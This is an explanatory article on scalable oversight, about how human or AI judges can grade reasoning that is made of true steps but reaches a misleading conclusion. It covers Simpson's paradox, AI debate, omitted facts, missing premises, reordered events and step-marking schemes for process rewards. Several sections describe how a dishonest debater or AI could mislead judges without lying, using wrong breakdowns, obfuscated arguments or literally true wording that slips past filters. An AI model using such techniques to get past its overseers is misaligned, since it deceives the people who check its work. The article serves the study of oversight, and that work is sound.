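# Can overseers credit correct steps inside misleading arguments without being misled?

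## What does it mean to credit a correct step in a misleading argument?

When an AI system answers a hard question, it usually writes out some reasoning along with the answer. The overseer, the person or trusted AI system responsible for evaluating that output, can use the reasoning to help decide whether to trust the answer. But an argument can consist mostly or even entirely of correct statements and still reach a conclusion that is false or that the statements do not support. The overseer then has to credit the correct statements, find what is wrong, and refuse to accept the conclusion. Researchers treat this as part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot fully check.

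Here, a step is one stated claim or inference in an argument, and the judge is whoever marks that argument. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert-annotated solutions for oversight experiments, uses "judge" for "a human or trusted model". An overseer may use several judges. The verdict is the judgement on the whole argument or its conclusion, as distinct from the judge's marks for its steps.

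### A drug report in which every figure is right

Suppose an overseer asks an AI system whether a drug works. The system reports that 90 of 100 treated patients recovered, against 160 of 200 untreated patients. That is 90 percent against 80 percent, so the drug helps. The example is hypothetical, and every figure in it is right. But some patients were much sicker than others when treatment began, and the counts by severity look like this:

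| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 87 of 90 recovered (96.7%) | 136 of 140 recovered (97.1%) |
| Severe cases | 3 of 10 recovered (30%) | 24 of 60 recovered (40%) |
| All patients | 90 of 100 recovered (90%) | 160 of 200 recovered (80%) |

The untreated patients did better among both the mild and the severe cases. The treated group has a higher overall recovery rate only because nine in ten of its members had a mild case, compared with seven in ten of the untreated, and mild cases nearly always recover with or without the drug. If both groups had the same mix of patients as the whole sample (230 mild and 70 severe), the recovery rates would be about 81 percent with treatment and 84 percent without.

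Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it occurs in real data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early Covid-19 figures, in which a larger share of known cases were fatal in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China.

An overseer who refuses to conclude that the drug helps should not therefore conclude that it does harm. The counts give no good reason to think it helps, but only a weak reason to think it does harm. One more recovery among the ten severe cases would have brought the treated patients level, and one more among the mild cases would have put them ahead.

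### Four questions about a step

A line in the drug report can be "correct" in several senses, and the report does well on most of them.

*Is the step true?* It is true that 90 of the 100 treated patients recovered. *Does it follow from its premises?* The two counts do imply that the treated patients recovered at a higher rate. That step is locally valid, meaning that it follows correctly from the premises it uses, whether or not those premises are true. If the system had misread the first count as 95, the comparison would still have followed, but from a false premise. *Is it relevant?* Recovery counts are clearly relevant to whether a drug works, while a remark about the colour of the tablets could be true but irrelevant. *Do the steps together suffice for the conclusion?* In the drug report they do not, because nothing in it rules out that the treated patients were simply less ill.

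Philosophers drew most of these distinctions long before anyone wanted to grade a language model's reasoning. In classical logic, an argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Everyday arguments seldom meet that standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes a looser test, which goes back to a 1977 textbook by Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair. Under this test, premises should be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. A premise is relevant if it lends the conclusion any support, and the premises are sufficient if they lend enough. The overall recovery rates are relevant but not sufficient. A reader who knew nothing about severity could reasonably take them as some evidence for the drug, but should stop doing so after seeing the table.

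*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts the criteria that AI researchers use to judge reasoning steps into four types: groundedness (the step agrees with the information in the question), validity (it contains no error of inference or calculation), coherence (earlier steps have supplied what it needs) and utility (it contributes to reaching the right answer). A step can easily meet one criterion and fail another. If a model writes that Einstein died in 1965 when the question gives the year as 1955, the step is ungrounded. If the question gives no year, but the model has already written that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, the same step is invalid. If a model adds 42 to 16 without having explained where the 42 came from, the step is incoherent even if the arithmetic is correct.

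All of these criteria apply to one step at a time, whereas sufficiency is a property of the steps taken together. A judge can still account for sufficiency by counting "so the drug helps" as a step and marking that step invalid. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which proposes a way of training AI systems to score steps, relies on a similar move. It starts from the principle that a chain of reasoning is correct if and only if every step is. The principle holds for the drug report only if the judge treats the last line as an inference that could fail. A judge who checks the figures and treats the conclusion as a summary of them will pass everything.

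Even a judge who examines the last line needs the counts by severity, which the drug report leaves out. The judge also needs to know when doctors recorded severity. If they recorded it before treatment began, comparing patients of the same severity is right. If they recorded it a week later, after the drug had turned many severe cases into mild ones, splitting the patients by severity would hide the drug's benefit. The overall rates would then be the fairer comparison, provided that the two groups started out alike. According to the encyclopedia's article on the paradox, statistics alone cannot in general distinguish these two situations, so one has to know how the data came about.

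Some marking schemes have a label that can cover steps that are true but still a problem. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) asked people to label each step of a mathematical solution positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step could be subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea. This label let the researchers put off deciding whether such steps should count for or against a solution. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave fact-checking models a separate verdict for claims that are literally true but omit context that would change the impression they give, and found that model judges use such verdicts too little.

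People also find the category hard. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders argued for assigned answers, and raters looked for false statements and for misleading ones (technically true, but likely to push the listener towards the wrong answer). Of all the categories, raters agreed least about misleading statements, scoring 0.36 and 0.44 on two scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Arguments as clean as the drug report also seem to be unusual. Persuaders mostly mixed misleading statements with false ones, and only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements and no false ones.

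### Two ways to fail

A judge can accept a bad conclusion because some of the steps toward it are correct. Given the drug report, such a judge looks up the two counts, redoes the division, finds no mistake and approves the drug. A judge can fail this way even after noticing the flaw. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares model judges with human graders of students' mathematics, describes a case in which Google's Gemini identified a student's early error in simplifying a function. It still awarded 11 marks out of 14, on the ground that the later logic "remained valid", although the later work was about the wrong function.

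A judge can also reject correct steps because the conclusion is bad. Someone who has heard elsewhere that the drug is useless goes back to the drug report, decides that 90 recoveries in 100 sounds too good, and marks the count as an error. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) induced a similar mistake in AI models. They showed the models worked solutions to physics problems and changed only the answer presented as known to be correct. When that answer contradicted a sound solution, the models reported errors in the solution far more often, usually at a step in the middle. They also overlooked real errors when the supplied answer agreed with a solution's wrong conclusion. All seven models showed both effects.

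A judge who is stricter about everything will accept fewer bad conclusions but also reject more good steps. General leniency has the opposite effect.

### What to believe, what to reward, what to repair

If an overseer accepts the drug report's conclusion because its steps are correct, the harm is obvious: patients take a drug that does nothing for them. Rejecting the correct steps does less obvious harm. The report's counts are part of the evidence against it, since the mild and severe recoveries have to add up to 90 and 160. An overseer who discards those totals along with the conclusion loses a way to check the table that refutes it.

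An overseer might also reject the drug report for a bad reason, such as a hunch that somebody invented the numbers. The verdict is right this time, but the next misleading report may contain numbers that the overseer can confirm, and then the hunch won't help. Recchia and colleagues complain that most oversight experiments have measured whether judges reach the right verdict, and few have checked whether the judges found the real flaw.

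Decisions about reward arise because developers train models by scoring what they produce. Under outcome supervision the score depends on the final answer alone. Under process supervision it depends on the steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the outcome reward as 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise, and the process reward as a sum over the steps:

$$R_{\text{proc}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

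Here $r_t$ is the score for step $t$. The drug report can be divided into four steps: the treated count, the untreated count, the comparison of rates, and the conclusion. If each good step earns one point, this simple kind of process supervision gives an argument for a useless drug three points out of four, and the system could earn more by adding further true figures. Outcome supervision gives the argument no points, so the two accurate counts score no better than invented ones would have.

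Another weakness of outcome supervision is that wrong reasoning can produce a right answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of the two methods, on grade-school problems. Both led to similar rates of wrong final answers. But among solutions with the right answer, the best model trained directly on final answers still made a reasoning error in about 12 percent, against under 4 percent for the best model trained on steps. The 12 percent figure is imprecise, ranging from 2 percent if both human raters had to see the error to 23 percent if only one did. Lightman and colleagues point out that process supervision also shows an overseer where the mistake is, while a wrong final answer shows only that there is one.

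Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 failed solutions that a model had written during training. In 88 percent of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and on average the correct opening made up 34 percent of the steps. Training on final answers alone gives those correct steps the same negative signal as the error that followed.

The same openings are useful for repair. If a judge can identify the step that went wrong, the system can keep everything before it and write a new continuation, as *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes. Liu and colleagues tried such restarts on 30 problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition. On eight problems the model had failed in all 32 of its attempts, and restarting from the correct part of a failed attempt produced at least one solution. Some of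 that gain may come from extra tries, because the model got 32 new continuations for every opening it reused. Still, many failures on hard problems seem to start from usable work, and *InT* (2026) likewise found that failed solutions often contain many correct steps before the first mistake.

The drug report needs a slightly different repair, which is mainly to add the severity figures that the system left out. The counts can stay, and only the last line has to be removed.

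### Debate

Someone else has to supply those figures, because the system that wrote the drug report has no incentive to. Debate is one proposal for getting them to the judge. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and the judge decides which one won. In the original version, from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), each system states an answer, and then they take turns making short statements, each trying only to win. The judge might follow an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing", which already makes usefulness count as well as truth.

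Irving and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to consider every fact about both places, because each debater has a reason to raise whatever hurts the other's case most. The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

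Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can only question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The type of judge also matters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped human judges, but the results for weaker AI judges were mixed.

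The drug report on its own is a consultancy, in which one system argues to the judge without an opponent. In a debate, the opponent could accept every figure in the report and respond with the table of mild and severe cases. The first system might reply that doctors recorded severity only after treatment had begun, and the judge would then only need to determine when they recorded it. This assumes the judge can trust the table. Irving and colleagues warn that debate works only if the evidence the debaters reveal cannot be a lie. An opponent who could invent severity counts could discredit an honest drug report as easily as a misleading one.

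## How can correct steps add up to a misleading argument?

A debater can mislead a judge without lying. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019 with people in every role. Two debaters who understood a physics puzzle argued in front of a judge who found it confusing. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. Most of the puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose problems require a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The early free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

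The team noticed that dishonest debaters often broke the problem down in the wrong way. Their individual claims were then true, but within that breakdown they supported the wrong answer.

One of the puzzles asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. A dishonest debater could argue that the ice and bubble together take up more room than the meltwater, that the air escapes during melting, and that the level therefore falls because the total volume has shrunk (this argument is an illustration, not one from the experiment). The first two claims are true, but the level stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the cube weighs practically the same after melting as before. All the extra room it took up was above the waterline. A judge who checks the first two claims will find nothing wrong with them, because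 the mistake is in comparing total volumes.

The team also had the impression that debates went worse when they followed the dishonest debater's breakdown and the honest debater could only attack it than when the roles were reversed. The researchers therefore had both debaters present an argument at the same time and let each attack the other's. They give no counts for any of this, so it is best read as a report from people who watched many debates.

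### Facts left out

Someone who knows enough physics can spot the flaw in the ice-cube argument by thinking about it, but a reader could not have worked out the counts by severity missing from the drug report by thinking harder.

*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) gives a political example of such an omission. A politician says that unemployment has fallen to its lowest level in half a century, so the government's economic policies are working. The rate did drop to 3.5 percent, but the politician leaves out that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work and that many discouraged workers no longer counted as unemployed. The politician also leaves out that hiring was particularly strong in hospitality and retail, but that omission hardly matters. Every argument leaves out most facts, so a judge needs a way to tell which omissions are important.

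Tang and colleagues propose a method called TRACER, which first sorts the available evidence into what the claim mentions and what it leaves out. A language model then writes down the message a listener would take away, lists the assumptions behind it, and works out for each assumption whether the message would still hold if that assumption were false. If it would not, the method looks for omitted evidence relevant to that assumption. This step excludes the evidence about strong hiring in retail and keeps the evidence about discouraged workers.

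The researchers tested this on 2,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Adding TRACER to an existing fact-checking method raised the share of half-truths the method caught from 38 to 67 percent. The share of its "half-true" verdicts that were right also rose slightly, from 54 to 55 percent, so the method was not just labeling more claims half-true at random. However, the evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles, so journalists had already found the missing facts, which an overseer will often have to find first.

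Models can miss an omission even when they have the full story. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a news headline and picture along with the full article, and asked whether the headline and picture misled readers by leaving something out. Half of the 1,000 test cases did. A small version of the open model Qwen3-VL caught 42 percent of the misleading cases and raised a false alarm on 5 percent of the others. The variant trained to reason at length before answering caught 71 percent, but its false alarms rose to 32 percent. In the largest version, both variants caught 76 percent, but the false alarm rate was 4 percent without reasoning and 19 percent with it. The extra reasoning seems to have made these models more likely to call any case misleading, without making them much better at distinguishing misleading cases from the others.

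### The missing premise

The unemployment claim has a second problem. Even if all the new jobs had been good ones, something other than the government's policies might have created them. The politician says that the figures demonstrate success but gives no premise connecting them to the policies.

*MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset built around missing premises of this kind, made up of false health claims that cite a real study for something it does not show. One claim is that hydroxychloroquine cures Covid-19. The cited study found that a related drug, chloroquine, reduced infection with a coronavirus. That is an accurate report of the finding, but the study used cell cultures and the virus that causes SARS. To get from the study to the claim, a reader has to assume that the two drugs work alike, that the two viruses respond alike, and that results in cell cultures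 also hold in patients.

The dataset represents this as an argument with gaps. If $p_0$ is the accurate premise, $\bar{c}$ the false claim, and $\bar{p}_1, \dots, \bar{p}_N$ the false premises that a reader has to supply, then

$$\{p_0\} \not\Rightarrow \bar{c} \qquad \text{but} \qquad \{p_0, \bar{p}_1, \dots, \bar{p}_N\} \Rightarrow \bar{c}$$

The arrow means strong support, not strict proof, which medical studies seldom provide. The judge has to write out the other premises and check them, because $p_0$ is true and checking it more carefully will not help.

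Glockner and colleagues collected 527 articles from Health Feedback, a site that reviews health claims with the help of scientists. Three master's students searched the articles for misrepresented studies, which yielded 184 arguments containing 435 gaps. The researchers then gave language models the false claim, the accurate premise, and one fact about the study that exposed a gap, such as its use of cell cultures. The models had to write the missing premise and identify which of nine fallacies that premise involved.

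GPT-4's first choice of fallacy was right for 32 percent of the gaps, compared with 22 percent for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and 13 percent for random guessing. GPT-4 did much better at writing the missing premises. Depending on the prompt, people judged that 67 to 87 percent of its premises would bridge the gap, compared with 17 to 23 percent of Llama 2's. So GPT-4 could usually work out what was missing but often named the fallacy incorrectly. Human annotators also often disagreed about the names, and their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An overseer mostly needs the premise, so the 32 percent probably understates how well GPT-4 did the useful part of the task.

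But Missci made the task easier than it would be in practice, because every claim was false and the model was given the fact that exposed the flaw in plain words. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaced those plain words with passages from the studies. Models trained to check scientific claims then accepted between 37 and 56 percent of 84 false claims.

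General-purpose models were more likely to accept false claims after seeing the evidence. GPT-4 rated 4 percent of the false claims as true when the researchers showed it no study, and 27 percent after it had read the relevant passages. For Llama 3, the figure rose from 8 to 44 percent. The passages were genuine and included the ones that exposed the gaps, yet they made false conclusions more believable. These models are old by now, but an overseer has to worry about the same mechanism.

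Telling a model to look for fallacies doesn't help much. In preliminary experiments, models reported fallacies in 85 to 99 percent of false claims and in 78 to 99 percent of true ones. Nearly every inference from a study to the wider world relies on some unstated premise, so a determined critic can always find one. The overseer needs to know whether that premise is true, which takes evidence. Missci appeals to the principle of total evidence, which requires an argument of this kind to take account of all the relevant evidence available. The rest of the misused study is an obvious place to start looking.

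### True events in the wrong order

Suppose Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If someone tells the story with the evening with John before the violence, each event still happened, but it sounds as if Amy provoked Mike. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) uses an example like this to introduce MontageLie, a test made up of such stories.

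They began with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into a list of events in chronological order, and an algorithm shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new story from the shuffled list, one event at a time, with the instruction that each event happened after the ones before it. The researchers controlled how badly they scrambled a story by counting the pairs of events that ended up in reverse order. For $n$ events,

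$$\text{shuffle degree} = \frac{\text{reversed pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The easiest lies to spot had a shuffle degree between 0.80 and 0.90, and the hardest between 0.05 and 0.15. A story with ten events has 45 pairs, so the hardest lies reverse only three to six of them. In a sample of 200 lies, human checkers found that nearly all kept the original's events intact but changed its meaning.

Zheng and colleagues then measured how often an evaluator scored the true summary higher than the lie, where guessing would get 50 percent. FactScore, a widely used method that splits a text into small facts and checks each against the source, got 50.5 percent. The true summary and the lie contain the same events, so any score that depends only on separate marks for those events must be the same for both. When GPT-4o mini, the model that did the checking inside FactScore, read each text as a whole instead,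 it got 64.2 percent. That is still poor, but splitting up the text had removed information that the model could use.

One could object that these stories do contain false statements, because "Mike was violent after Amy went out with John" is false. That seems right, and it suggests a repair, which is to treat the order of events as something to check. Zheng and colleagues do this with a method they call DoveScore. It separates events from descriptions that have no place in time, such as the fact that octopuses have three hearts, and computes

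$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha) \, S_D$$

Here $S_E$ is the share of events that match the source, $S_D$ is the same share for descriptions, and $\alpha$ is the proportion of all facts that are events. The order score $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the shuffle degree of the matched events.

DoveScore reached 65.3 percent, far above FactScore but only about one point above GPT-4o mini reading the whole text. On the hardest lies it did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini. The formula explains part of this, because it counts every reversed pair equally, including pairs of unrelated scenes. A lie that reverses a tenth of the pairs still gets an order score of 0.9, even if one of those pairs is the violence and the evening with John. To tell which reversals matter, a judge has to know what the order is supposed to explain.

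### Literally true and still misleading

A judge who thinks to check the order of events in the shuffled stories can find something false. But some sentences pass every logical test and still leave the reader with a false belief. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her". Most readers will assume that the fight came first, and many will assume that it contributed to the decision. If John had already decided before the fight, the sentence is literally consistent with the facts but misleading.

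Some fact-checking software translates claims into formal logic and accepts whatever follows from verified premises. Suppose the software has verified that tariffs for France will go up by 10 percent. Someone then claims that tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up by 10 percent. The software accepts this because, in logic, "A" implies "A or B". But a reader will conclude that other countries may well face higher tariffs, which the premise doesn't support. "It is possible that tariffs for France will go up" also follows from the premise, but it makes a settled matter sound uncertain.

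Both tariff claims are sound, but whether a claim misleads depends on what people infer from it. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) accept that this limits what such methods can deliver. They add that breaking a claim into parts may preserve its truth but not what it implies, and in the 121 works they reviewed they found no criterion for when doing so preserves even truth. They think the objection is weaker for purely arithmetical claims, and point to a checker of financial claims that accepted none of 600 incorrect ones.

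Chan and colleagues propose a remedy they call claim expansion. A language model lists the further conclusions a reader would probably draw from a claim, a logical system checks each one, and the claim's score is the share that pass. The tariff claim would lose points because nothing supports the inference about other countries. Chan and colleagues have not tested the idea, and a problem they raise with a different proposal also applies to this one. When people hear that the Federal Reserve might raise interest rates, they naturally infer that it also might not. That inference is acceptable but does not follow in formal logic, so claim expansion would mark down an honest statement. And because the score is an average, a claim with nine harmless implications and one dangerous one would still score 0.9.

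Chan and colleagues argue that an AI system could learn to mislead people with wording like "France or some other countries" if a filter stopped plain falsehoods but let this through. Without the filter, the system might have little reason to use such wording, because a plain falsehood is more persuasive.

### Asking whether the claims support the answer

After the first physics debates, the OpenAI researchers moved to a stricter format. Each side stated a few claims, one disputed point became the subject of the next round, and the winner of the last round won the debate. This made it harder for dishonest debaters to dodge questions, but it created a problem that Barnes and Christiano call "misleading implications" in *Debate update*. The honest debater had to dispute one of the opponent's claims, and had no good choice if every claim was true.

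The remedy was to add a question to every argument: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" Barnes and Christiano call this the meta-debate question, and either side can make it the subject of the next round. In the ice-cube puzzle, the honest debater can now concede that the cube shrinks and that the air escapes, and dispute only whether this makes the water level fall. The next round would be about whether the extra room was above or below the waterline, which a layperson has some chance of judging. Barnes and Christiano do not report how much adding the question improved judges' accuracy.

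The question should work well when the honest debater knows what is wrong with the inference and can explain it. Omitted facts are harder because the question, taken literally, concerns only what the debaters have said in that round, so it does not help if neither has mentioned the missing fact.

The tariff claim follows from the evidence, so it would also pass if the judge were asked only whether it does. The judge is actually asked which answer is *better*, and that helps here. An opponent can offer "tariffs for France will go up", which is more informative and suggests nothing false. A judge who sees only one answer can't make that comparison.

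The remedy also gives the honest debater no way to know when to use it. Barnes and Christiano show why with a small example from formal logic. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false statement F by picking a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claiming both A and "A implies F". If A is true, "A implies F" is false, and the honest debater should attack the inference. If A is false, "A implies F" counts as true under the usual rules of logic, and the honest debater should attack A instead. An honest debater who knows that F is false but knows nothing about A can only guess which claim to attack. The dishonest debater can then defend each claim in the same way, and after enough rounds this produces an obfuscated argument, a long argument known to be flawed in which neither the judge nor the opponent can find the flawed step.

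A judge without an opponent can still ask whether the claims support the answer, but also has to find the gaps an opponent would have pointed out. TRACER's procedure is a reasonable model for this. The judge writes down what a reader would conclude, adds any premise the argument needs to reach that conclusion, and considers whether the conclusion would still hold if that premise were false. If it would not, the judge has to check whether the premise is true, as with the drug report's unstated premise that both groups were equally ill.

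## How should a correct step after a mistake be marked?

Sometimes an argument has a false premise, and the steps after it follow correctly from that premise. Suppose an AI system has to work out the bill for six boxes at $17 each, with $8 for their delivery, and five lamps at $9 each. It writes four lines:

1. Six boxes at $17 cost $112.
2. With $8 delivery, that makes $120.
3. Five lamps at $9 cost $45.
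4. The total is $165.

Six seventeens are 102, so line 1 is wrong and the bill should be $155. Line 3 is true and has nothing to do with the boxes. Lines 2 and 4 are correct additions that start from a wrong number. Each of them is an inherited error, a locally valid step with a false result or false support because an earlier step was wrong. Researchers and examiners mark such lines in at least four ways:

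| Convention | Boxes, $112 | With delivery, $120 | Lamps, $45 | Total, $165 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-error rule | wrong | unmarked | unmarked | unmarked |
| Credit for local validity | wrong | right | right | right |
| Penalty for building on an error | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Separate labels | original error | inherited error | correct | inherited error |

### Stopping at the first mistake

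Under the first-error rule, the judge marks steps up to the first mistake and leaves the rest blank. Lightman and colleagues used it for PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematical solutions, which other researchers have since used to train verifiers. They wanted a fair comparison between process and outcome supervision, and labels beyond the first mistake would have given process supervision an even bigger advantage. The rule also saves labour, because a judge who cannot look up the answer has to find a mistake to reject a solution and can stop at the first one.

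Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the same rule in *ProcessBench*, a test of 3,400 mathematical solutions, but for a different reason. They argue that after an error, what counts as a correct step becomes debatable. If a solution finds that x is 2 when it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number.

Experts can disagree even about where the first error is. Zheng and colleagues asked experts with doctoral-level mathematics to mark the first error in each solution until three gave the same answer, with a limit of five experts per solution. They had to discard about 30 percent of the solutions. Marking every later line as well would presumably have caused more disagreement.

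In the shopping example, the rule gives no credit for the correct lamp price, only because that step comes after the mistake. The same sentence would have got credit if the system had priced the lamps first. The rule also hides any second mistake. If the system had wrongly priced the lamps at $54, the judge would have left that line blank too.

Leaving a step unmarked loses more information when that step corrects the mistake. Suppose the system adds, "Six seventeens are actually 102, so the boxes with delivery come to $110." That is the most useful line in the solution, but under the first-error rule it gets no mark. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested three verifiers on solutions that all reached the right answer. The best verifier judged 98 percent of the error-free solutions correctly, but only 88 percent of those that contained a mistake and then a correction.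 For the worst verifier, the figure fell from 79 to 27 percent. Whether that drop is a fault depends on how one combines the marks for the steps. If a single bad step is enough to fail a solution, a verifier that rightly flags the original mistake will be counted as misjudging the solution.

Yang and colleagues propose two rules for the steps after an error. A step that builds on the error is wrong, and a step that corrects it or starts a new, error-free approach is right. The second rule covers the correction to the bill. The rules don't quite cover the line about the lamps, which neither builds on the error nor corrects it, though the sensible reading is that this line is right.

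Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, score the state of the argument so far instead of the single step. For each step $t$, their model estimates the probability $\alpha_t$ that the step breaks a valid argument and the probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs a broken one. If $g_t$ is the probability that no unresolved error remains after step $t$, then

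$$g_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,g_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(1-g_{t-1}), \qquad g_0 = 1$$

Suppose, using made-up probabilities, that the model assigns line 1 of the bill a 90 percent chance of breaking the argument, and the other three lines no chance of breaking or repairing it. The score falls to 0.1 after line 1 and stays there. If the system then adds its correction, and the model assigns that an 80 percent chance of repairing the argument, the score rises to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. The line about the lamps gets a score of 0.1 although it is true. That score is a fair description of the bill at that point, but an overseer who read it as a score for the line itself would reject a correct statement.

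### Marks for carrying on correctly

A mathematics examiner who gave one mark per line would probably award the bill three out of four. Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* includes "error carried forward", which means that a learner who takes a wrong value into later working may still get marks if that working is correct given the mistake. AQA, an English exam board, calls these follow-through marks. SQA's *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024), written for Scottish schools, requires markers to mark all the working after an error.

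Qualifications Scotland's *2026 Mathematics Higher* (2026) gives marking instructions for an exam question in which candidates solve an equation with logarithms that leads to $x(x+2) = 2^3$. A candidate who takes $2^3$ to be 6 but solves the resulting quadratic correctly gets three marks out of four, despite the wrong answer. Another candidate reaches the right quadratic, but through a line that does not follow from the one before, and gets one mark out of four.

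This makes sense for an exam, where marks are meant to measure what a candidate can do. Someone who writes 112 + 8 = 120 has shown that they can add. But an overseer usually wants to know whether to pay $165, and a score of three out of four is a bad guide to that.

The Scottish rules have two exceptions that an overseer could adopt. First, a candidate can earn follow-through marks only if the later working is about as difficult as it would have been without the mistake. In SQA's example, a candidate miscopies a quadratic equation as a much simpler one and loses the mark for solving it. An AI system can also make a convenient mistake that turns a hard proof into an easy one, and the easy proof then shows little. Second, when a question asks the candidate to show that a given result holds, the last mark is normally not available as follow-through. An overseer deciding whether to accept a conclusion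 could apply that exception to the last line of every argument.

Scottish markers also use different symbols for different kinds of correct work. A tick means the working is right, a cross-tick means it is right given an earlier error, and a double cross-tick means it is right but irrelevant or insufficient. A roof-shaped mark shows that something is missing, so a marker would use it for the missing severity figures in the drug report. On the shopping bill, the lamps would get a tick, and lines 2 and 4 would get cross-ticks. These marks distinguish inherited errors from correct steps, and that information is lost only when the marker adds up the total.

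### Penalising steps that build on the error

*AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter convention. It contains 3,872 chains of reasoning about sound recordings, divided into 23,497 steps. A step that is locally valid and only restates or organises what came before counts as correct, even after an earlier error. But a step is marked wrong if it takes an earlier error as fact and uses it to advance the argument.

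In the shopping example, lines 1, 2 and 4 are therefore wrong, and the step about the lamps is right. If line 2 had only repeated that the boxes cost $112, it would have counted as correct.

A wrong step also gets a label for the type of error, and a step that builds on an earlier mistake takes the type of that mistake. If a model's reasoning includes a dog bark that isn't in the recording and later uses the bark to choose an answer, both steps are labeled as errors about what is in the recording. This preserves the original cause, but a later step with this label could be either a new mistake of the same type or an inherited one.

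The instructions for annotators add that a false claim counts as an error only if the final answer contains it or a later step relies on it in deriving that answer. If the system had priced the boxes at $112 and then left them out of the order, the annotator would mark that line correct. The marks therefore show whether a false claim affected the answer, so an overseer who wants to reuse individual claims can't assume that a claim marked "correct" is true.

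Penalising every step that uses an error can also make one slip look like many. The bill contains one mistake but gets three bad marks, and a longer calculation would get more. Zhao and colleagues reduce this effect a little. They ask models to score steps from −1 to 1, and suggest −0.6 to −0.8 for a step that passes on an error if the original mistake got −0.8 to −1. An early slip still leads to a much larger total penalty than a late one.

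### Tracing an error to its source

To label original and inherited errors separately, a judge has to know which steps depend on which. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) propose identifying these dependencies with premise-augmented reasoning chains (PARCs), which are solutions that list, for every step, the earlier steps it relies on.

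They define the premises of step $s_i$ as a set $P_i$ of earlier steps with two properties. The set must be enough to check the step, and it must contain nothing superfluous. With $F = 1$ for a step that a judge can verify and $F = 0$ for one that the judge cannot,

$$F(s_i \mid P_i) = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad F(s_i \mid P_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } s_j \in P_i$$

Every line can use the question itself as a premise. On the shopping bill, lines 1 and 3 rely on no earlier lines because the prices are in the question. Line 2 relies on line 1. Line 4 relies on lines 2 and 3, but not directly on line 1, because someone who has the $120 no longer needs the $112.

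A language model extracts these premises. It can either read the question and all the steps so far and list everything the new step relies on, or check each earlier step separately to decide whether it is a premise. The second method takes $n(n-1)/2$ queries for $n$ steps and was less accurate, as models often included indirect premises, such as line 1 for line 4. On grade-school problems with correct solutions, 89 percent of the premises GPT-4o proposed were right with the first method and 75 percent with the second.

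The model then checks each step for mathematical errors within the step itself, and for logical errors by comparing the step only with its premises. Line 1 fails because of the multiplication error, and lines 2, 3 and 4 pass. At this stage, the marks are the same as an examiner's.

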